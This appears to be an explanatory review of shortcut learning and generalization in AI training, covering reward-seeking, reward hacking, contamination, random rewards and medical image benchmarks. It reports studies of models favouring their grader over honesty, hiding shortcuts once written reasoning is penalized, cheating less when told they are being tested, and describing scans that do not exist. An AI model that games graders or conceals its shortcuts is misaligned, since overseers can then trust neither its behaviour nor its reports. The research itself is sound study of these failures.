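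The content of the answers in the advice data mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out that step, misbehavior was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. The success of the advice data therefore does not show that advice is a uniquely good format. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the benefit to better explanations of why an action is right, which is plausible, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too.

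Training on documents that contained no example answers to users also helped. After the researchers trained a model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

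### Behaving well for the grader

A model might also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The grader's preference predicts reward in every training environment, which makes it an unusually effective shortcut feature, but following it leads to the right action only when the grader is right. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

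Good behavior alone cannot reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards good behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. According to the first set, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in Python, called a list comprehension, while the developer preferred an ordinary for-loop. The second set reversed the preferences. The measure is

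grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂,

where rate₁ is how often the first copy uses the comprehension and rate₂ is how often the second does. If the rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that always used comprehensions, whatever anyone preferred, would have a gap of zero. Reversing the preferences also separates obedience to the grader from a mere habit of using whatever the documents mention.

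Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across three neutral choices of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow as training continued. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero. Because the comparison follows one run over time, it is fairly direct evidence that reward training made the model more sensitive to the grader.

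The same pattern appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In the other, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The difference in teaching had little effect on honesty early in training but a large effect late in training. A late-stage model could therefore do well on an honesty test because it predicted that the grader would reward honesty, then behave differently under another grader.

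To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues used models whose tendencies they knew. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, Redwood Research's reward-hacking training raised the grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly. The researchers also trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the test correctly identified whom each version favored.

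These checks support the method, but the main result comes from intermediate versions of one model and does not show how the released o3 behaves after safety training. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from another developer. Anthropic reported that an internal monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. However, a model can be aware of its grader without acting on that awareness.

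### A weak method or narrow data?

One interpretation of these failures is that poor generalization is a basic weakness of alignment by reward. A reward depends only on a model's behavior, so it cannot distinguish a model with good values from a reward-seeker that behaves identically whenever a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing misconduct may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. Van der Weij and colleagues predict in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) that varied training can favor reward-seeking, so more varied data may not help either.

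The other view is that developers have trained on too narrow a range of cases, and that better data will fix much of the problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces surprising behaviors to patterns that developers had not noticed in their data. One model had learned to reject true statements as well as false ones. Removing examples that rejected false statements reduced this behavior, and so did adding examples that accepted true ones. The 248 harmless rewrites worked in a similar way, by separating the wording of a request from its intent.

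Better training methods can also carry over to tests that researchers did not train on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on larger models. But the agents worked on failures that public benchmarks could already measure, so the results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test.

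Earlier material can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. The alignment examples alone did not determine which values the models would learn. This ambiguity underlies both views, and the documents helped resolve it.

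This progress has not yet made alignment training reliable. Anthropic has applied the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet in December 2026, Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This assessment is consistent with either view because it describes how well current training generalizes, not the best that reward training could achieve.

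Later training on flawed rewards is a harder test of good conduct. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. They hoped the model could then learn to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned. The model described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The documents had also caused some misalignment before the reward training, mainly on one test, but the difference remained when that test was excluded.

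This seems to conflict with the lasting benefits that Kutasov and colleagues found, but they followed their documents with rewards for harmless behavior, while Jose and Stastny followed theirs with rewards for cheating. Jose and Stastny's documents also had to override an existing association between cheating and misconduct. When they used documents to create a new association instead, between cheating and particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Training documents can therefore influence what a model learns from rewards, but there is little evidence that they can protect it from rewards that favor misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

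## How tests expose competence that does not carry over

Developers usually check a trained model with a *held-out test*, which scores the model on part of their data that they set aside before training. This exposes a model that has only memorized its training cases, but it cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut feature predicts the answer in the held-out cases as well as it did in training.

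### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. One of its examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can only determine this difference. If the rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Testing on more data from the same weeks cannot show which pair is correct, yet about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak if D is 10, and about 5% if D is 2.

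Neural networks that score almost the same on a standard test can differ much more on altered images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

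The random seed can also affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others.

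In these examples, a shortcut and a better solution score equally well on the held-out test, but a test can also favor the shortcut. In the earlier GRPO example, moving entirely to the shortcut raised the score on familiar cases from 87.5% to 100%. D'Amour and colleagues call a failure of this kind structural and expect models trained in the same way to share it, whereas underspecified models fail in different ways. Training several copies with different seeds helps to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Their experiments used labels, but the point also applies to reward experiments with a single run per condition, such as *Spurious Tool Use*.

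### Measuring the failure

A *stress test* checks a specific requirement that the held-out test leaves open. Researchers commonly report the robustness gap (the loss of accuracy on changed cases) and two other measures:

- Worst-group error = the highest error rate in any group of cases, such as patients from one hospital.
- Switch rate = the share of cases in which the output changes during a counterfactual test of one feature.

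Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each contain a cue. The cue points to the right answer in 90 of them, and the model gets 88 of those right. It points to a wrong answer in the other 10, and the model gets only 2 of those right. Overall accuracy is 90%, but the worst-group error is 80%. Researchers then remove the cue from all 100 questions, which should not affect any answer. The model loses 40 correct answers and gains 5, so its accuracy falls to 55% and the robustness gap is 35 points. The switch rate is at least 45% because it counts both the losses and the gains, which partly offset each other in the robustness gap.

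Each measure can mislead when used alone. Finding the worst group requires choosing the groups first, and an error rate based on 10 cases is very rough. A model that gives the same answer to everything has a switch rate of zero. If the switched feature is causal, the output should change, and the failures are the cases where it does not.

### Ways of changing a case

The simplest change is to reword a problem while keeping its answer, or to replace its numbers and calculate the new answer. A program can turn one word problem into thousands this way, and a model that memorized the original may keep giving the old answer. Researchers can also reword a model's responses to see how much of the reward depends on wording. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased the policy's responses, which eliminated 43% of the gain in reward.

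Another test removes information the model needs to solve a problem. If the model still answers correctly, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%, so it had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

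Researchers can also search for the change that does the most damage. Longer searches find more failures. In the programming study that found faulty repairs for 28.5% of sampled tasks, a single attempt found them for only 18.4%. The results describe the worst case, which may be far from typical. Gupta and Joshi report that one search found tokens that made model judges accept over 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time and Qwen- or Gemma-based judges at most 23%.

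An adversarial failure may also be specific to one model. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, D'Amour and colleagues chose a small shift in the inputs to harm one trained model, and the shift tripled that model's error. It barely affected another model that differed only in its random features.

### When the model settles on an answer

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* measures how early a model commits to its answer, whereas the methods described so far compare outputs. A model's confidence should rise as it works through a problem, but a model that uses a shortcut may have high confidence from the start and write its reasoning afterward.

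The method cuts off the written reasoning after each step, adds the marker that introduces a final answer, and calculates the entropy of the model's prediction for what comes next. If four answers are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. Low entropy early in the reasoning suggests a shortcut. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer or what the shortcut might be.

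The researchers tested the method in three situations. In one, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor favored the correct answer. In the other two, they used models trained with GRPO in flawed environments. For mathematics, the flaw was either that each question's index number was its answer or that the checker accepted any number divisible by 5. The researchers counted a response as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or loophole but failed without it.

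For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the method's AUC for separating shortcuts from sound reasoning was 0.78 with the professor's hint, 0.87 with the index numbers and above 0.9 with the faulty checker. On programming problems, it was 0.64 to 0.77. Asking the model whether its answer would pass was worse than guessing in all three mathematics settings. GPT-4o, which read the written reasoning, was worse than the method at identifying shortcuts.

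These results come from small Qwen models and only difficult mathematics questions. On an easy question, a competent model might settle on the answer at once, so early commitment is better treated as a reason to run a counterfactual test than as proof of a shortcut.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without stopping it from taking shortcuts. This can make shortcuts harder to find by reading the reasoning, which otherwise seems a more direct method because models often describe them openly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent,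 while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Mentions of shortcuts fell, but unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, if the features in the solutions track actual shortcuts. Counting only the mentions would therefore have made the penalty appear to work. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. After such training, reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that there was none, though an admission is still good evidence of one.

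### How a score can rise without new skill

Training can raise a benchmark score for several reasons besides better reasoning. One is that the trained model gets more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A comparison that gives the trained model 16 attempts and the original model one would therefore show a large gain even if the two models were identical. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran published evaluations under standard conditions. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the published scores for two models were 7.87 and 6.14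 points higher than the reproduced ones.

A model may also simply decline fewer questions. Tu and colleagues compared an ordinary Qwen2.5-32B model with a version trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The ordinary model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered and the trained version left 63, but their accuracy on questions both attempted was about the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Guessing more often produces more correct answers but also more confident errors. Reward was not the only possible cause, since a version trained by imitation left only 76 unanswered.

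According to Gupta and Joshi, changing only how a program extracts the final answer can also change scores on MATH by up to 10 points. A model that learns to put its answer where the program searches for it will score higher without solving any more problems.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most striking examples of unexplained improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

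| What earned the reward | Gain, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a random half of responses) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to write code in its reasoning without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 90% or more. Prompting the model to use code also improved its accuracy.

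Using code more often cannot explain the whole gain unless the code answers also became more accurate. At the original success rates, a model that always used code would score 60.9%, a gain of only 11.5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the main cause was *contamination*, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. They think random rewards helped the model recall memorized solutions. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, rewarding at random gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They also found that some of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its initial score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that papers on reinforcement learning, including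 this one, often compare their results with baselines that are too low.

Shao and colleagues' own results partly support the contamination account. Random and wrong-answer rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. But on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training cutoff, the changes from all the substitute rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models, which are much less specialized in mathematics, mostly gained nothing from spurious rewards or got worse.

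Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, gains that contamination of the Qwen-Math models cannot explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards too, but replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem accompanied the strings. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's explanation is that the instruction can elicit useful behavior, which some random updates then reinforce.

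Researchers also disagree about how random rewards could favor useful behavior. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of each token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.60 can rise to 0.72, while one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Behavior that is already common therefore has more room to grow. But Chen, Li and colleagues derived bounds on this effect and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model more deterministic, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

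Wu, Zhang and colleagues' test is inconclusive, because long arithmetic may not benefit from the habits that help with competition problems. Contamination probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but not every gain reported since. Whatever the explanation, training with random rewards is a useful control. If it produces the same improvement or shortcut as the real reward, the content of the real reward was not needed.

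### How to read a drop

A fall in accuracy on changed problems can be as misleading as a rise on standard ones, because the changed problems may be harder or even impossible to solve. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve about 90% of five-step problems and 67% of twenty-step problems, without using any shortcut. Tu and colleagues note that unsolvable items and limits on answer length partly caused some reported collapses on complex problems. An audit cited by Gupta and Joshi found unprovable statements in benchmarks of formal proofs, along with loopholes that raised scores.

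Rewriting a test question can also leave it with two defensible answers or turn it into a question nobody would ask. The altered-arithmetic experiment, which put addition before multiplication, was a useful test of flexibility, but it is weak evidence of how a system will handle ordinary changes. Scores on small tests are also noisy, since one problem on a 30-problem test such as AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points.

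Comparing the gap before and after reward training controls for some of these problems, because both versions of the model face the same changed questions, but the choice of measure can still alter the conclusion. Suppose a model scores 70% on the original questions and 45% on the changed ones before training, then 90% and 60% after it. The gap grows from 25 points to 30, which suggests that the model has become more brittle. But the share of its original accuracy that it loses falls from 36% to 33%, and it solves more of the changed questions than before. The larger gap alone therefore does not show that training taught the model a shortcut.

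### Do better models become less brittle?

D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 networks with 30 copies of a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Images | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
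| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The larger network had a smaller robustness gap for every kind of image damage. With pixelated images, the gap fell from 56 points to 31. Differences between copies shrank for pixelation and changed brightness but grew for low contrast and, slightly, for motion blur, even though all the larger copies shared the same initial training. Larger scale therefore did not always make individual copies more predictable.

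*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports November 2026 tests of Anthropic's language models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but its behavior depended much more on a cue that should have made no difference. Peralice calls these results very tentative, and they do not show which part of training caused the change.

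Go provides a clearer case of high ability combined with a serious weakness. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by normal standards. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late. Human experts could learn the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

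Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses: training on hand-built positions of this kind, repeated training against new opponents, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the same strategy. KataGo did not learn from human games, so it cannot have picked up the weakness by imitating people. It is less clear whether a particular shortcut feature caused it.

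AI can also succeed in mathematics where no shortcut to a known answer exists. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question about the difficulty of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the proofs, both of which have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and that Lean checked the main result. Neither contamination nor a test-set shortcut can explain these results, because the models had no published solutions to memorize and Lean would reject an argument that only looks like a proof.

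These proofs are compatible with the weakness in Go because a model can fail many times in mathematics as long as the checker identifies the attempt that works, while KataGo must choose a move in every position, including those an opponent has chosen to cause a mistake. A system that treats patients or steers a car is usually more like KataGo, since it must act on each case and often has no checker to reject a wrong action in time.

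## Medical question answering and image diagnosis

Many medical benchmarks pair a question with a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide. Researchers can run a counterfactual test by removing or replacing the image while keeping the text. A model that still answers correctly may have used a shortcut, drawing its answer from the wording of the question, the answer options or a memory of the benchmark. However, the patient's history in the text may also be enough for a diagnosis.

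Such tests show that leading models can score well on image questions without the image, but rarely show why. One group of experiments compares the same model before and after training on reward. The reward appears to have strengthened a shortcut on one of four benchmarks.

### Removing and swapping the picture

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. When the images were removed, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.59% to 82.91% on the JAMA questions. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that the text was enough to answer most JAMA questions, so the small drop there is not evidence of a shortcut.

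A stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said require the picture. Some ask only for the diagnosis, with no description of the patient. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the models with the answer options in their original order and then shuffled.

| Model | Image | Image, shuffled options | No image | No image, shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
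| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 37.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 33.1 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 55.4 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 46.9 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Four of the models did much better than chance without the picture. GPT-4o did worse because it often refused to answer, which is the safer response when the evidence is missing.

When the picture was included, shuffling the answer options did little harm to scores, and the three strongest models improved slightly. A preference for certain answer positions therefore explains little of their ordinary scores. Without the picture, shuffling lowered those three models' scores by 4 to 6 points, a difference of only 7 to 11 questions per model.

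The content of the options mattered more. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell to 20.0%, the level of guessing. With the picture, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the wrong options had become easy to rule out. The original wrong options must therefore have contained a clue to the right answer. GPT-5 may have recognized the question from its options, or inferred from them which diagnosis the question writer had in mind.

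For another 40 questions, the researchers replaced the picture with one showing a condition named in a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as a brittle link between pictures and answers, though they acknowledge that the new pictures may be harder to read. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the picture. A model that ignored it would give the same answers before and after the swap, so if 83.3% were right before, at most 16.7% could be right afterward.

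Higher exam scores also did not carry over to writing chest X-ray reports. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 7 to 17 points on five question-answering benchmarks, but its reports matched radiologists' findings slightly less well (0.140 versus 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1).

None of this shows that reward training caused the shortcuts. The study compared finished models, and many of the questions are public, so the models may have memorized them in pretraining. The newer models guessed where GPT-4o refused, which might reflect reward training, but they differ from GPT-4o in many other ways.

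### Answers about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported an acute stroke on a nonexistent brain scan.

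The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. The prompt misled the model by falsely stating that it had one attachment, but a failed upload could do the same in a clinic.

These results concern the models, which often fail to notice missing evidence, but the study's most striking result is mainly about a benchmark. The researchers trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large collection of chest X-ray questions, without the images. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

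That model cannot process images, so many answers in ReXVQA must be inferable from the text alone. The larger models, which scored lower, may have answered by reading the X-rays instead of using the same clues. The result is also not evidence that reward caused the shortcut, because the small model learned by supervised fine-tuning.

Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. This measure does not correct for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

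Luck also affects the researchers' method of cleaning a benchmark, which removes every question that any of the tested models answered correctly without the image. It removed 77% of the 1,042 microscopy questions in MicroVQA. Three models guessing independently among five options would have removed 49%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is below chance. The cleaning tends to keep questions whose text points these models toward a wrong answer, so the low score is not a fair measure of how well GPT-5.1 reads slides. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

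Benchmark designers often look for flawed questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. In another experiment, GPT-5.1 was less accurate under that instruction than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. This check can therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text alone.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn to ignore images because training favors the easiest way to get the right answer. They did not test this, and they call for controlled training experiments.

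### The same model before and after reward training

*MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts text and images. One version learned from text-only medical questions, and another from PMC-VQA, a collection of questions that GPT-3.5 wrote about figures in medical papers. An answer earned +1 if it was correct and in the required format, and −1 otherwise. The text-only training raised the average score on six image benchmarks more than the image training did, an early hint that these benchmarks depend heavily on text.

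Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested the three models on 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Real image | Blank image | Altered image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Rewarded on text questions | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
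| Rewarded on image questions | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |

Training on image questions raised the model's accuracy by 20.3 points when it was tested without the image, but by only 2.3 points when it was tested with the real image, a gain within the margin of error. On these figures alone, the model seems to have learned mainly to answer without using the image.

Refusals are another possible explanation. The original model may sometimes have replied that it could see no image, which the test would count as wrong. Huang and colleagues' reward discourages such replies. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, while a refusal always scores −1, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. If the original model refused 37% of the questions when given no image and matched the trained model's accuracy on the rest, refusals would explain the entire rise.

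Zafar and colleagues do not report refusal rates, but their other results suggest that refusals explain part of the change. The version trained only on text questions also gained 12.5 points with no image. The version trained on image questions gained only 2.8 points with a blank image, when no file was missing. The advantage of a real image over a blank one barely changed, from 13.0 points to 12.5. Refusing less often would still be harmful when a scan is missing, because a model should ask for the scan rather than guess what it shows, but this is a different problem from ignoring a scan that is present.

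*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026), an earlier analysis of the same models, provides stronger evidence for a shortcut because it reports results by benchmark. On PMC-VQA, the dataset used for the image training, accuracy with a blank image rose from 29% to 48% after that training, while accuracy with the real image rose only from 50% to 57%. The version trained on text questions scored 30% with a blank image, so reward training on medical questions did not by itself cause the increase. On the other three benchmarks, the image training left accuracy with a blank image unchanged or lowered it.

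This pattern suggests that the model learned how the wording of PMC-VQA questions gives away answers. The result comes from 100 questions, but a 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The model's reliance on text grew during training on reward, so it is a reward-induced shortcut. The result does not show that reward is worse than imitation, because Zafar and colleagues did not test the versions that Huang and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4o's worked answers to PMC-VQA questions.

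The model's answers also became less sensitive to the image. Altering the image changed 48.2% of answers before training and 39.8% after training on image questions. (The two papers report the same averages for altered images, but the earlier one describes the altered image as a picture from another question and the later one as a scrambled version of the original.) On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, the share of changed answers fell from 43% to 29%, but the accuracy advantage of the real image over the altered one rose from 9 points to 17, so the changes that remained tracked the correct answer better.

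The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to whether it had used the picture. After the image training, 70% of responses described something supposedly visible in the picture, and in 61% of those, altering the picture didn't change the answer. Before training, the figure was 54.5%, so most of the problem already existed.

In one example, the version trained on image questions did better than the version trained on text questions. The researchers asked whether a liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal scan. The text-trained version noted that a chest X-ray gives a poor view of the liver but still called the liver normal, while the image-trained version declined to decide.

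### A reward for changing the answer

To discourage answers that ignore the picture, Zafar and colleagues added a *contrastive* term to the reward:

reward = 1 if the answer is right + 0.5 if the answer changes when a similar image replaces the real one.

The replacement image is the most similar one in the training pool with a different recorded answer. A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the model's answer changes when the image is replaced. The bonus also lets GRPO keep learning when every attempt at a question is correct, as long as some but not all of the answers change with the image.

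The term has two weaknesses. A wrong answer still earns 0.5 if it changes when the image is replaced. The term can also reward an unjustified change, because the replacement image's recorded answer may belong to a different question, so the original answer may still be right for the new image.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this reward on 5,778 image pairs and tested it on the same 400 questions. All figures are percentages.

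| Measure | Before training | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Accuracy, blank image | 43.5 | 51.0 |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5 | 50.8 |
| Wrong with real image, right with altered one | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Same answer with real and altered images | 51.8 | 69.8 |

Accuracy with the real image rose by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with an altered one fell by 8 points, which was also statistically significant.

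The researchers acknowledge that the last row is unfavorable. They designed the reward to make answers depend more on the picture, but altering the picture changed fewer answers than before. This also explains part of the improvement in the row above, because a model that changes its answers less often has fewer chances to go from wrong to right. If the rate in that row had fallen only in proportion to the number of changed answers, it would have dropped from 14.0% to about 8.8%, which is more than half of the actual drop to 6.0%.

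Familiarity with the benchmarks may explain some of the gain in accuracy. Three of the four benchmarks supplied training data, including PMC-VQA, where the gain was largest, at 15 points. On VQA-RAD, which supplied none, the gain was 6 points and could be due to chance. The study doesn't show how much the contrastive term contributed, because it compares the new model only with the original and with Huang and colleagues' two versions, not with a model trained on the same data without that term.

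### Longer lists and vaguer diagnoses

A diagnostic model can also exploit the way a checker scores its answers. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 959 pathology cases. The model reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue under a microscope, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further tests. After seeing the test results, it gives a final diagnosis. During training, a larger language model checked whether the true diagnosis was on the list. If it was at position i in a list of n, the reward was

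e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)).

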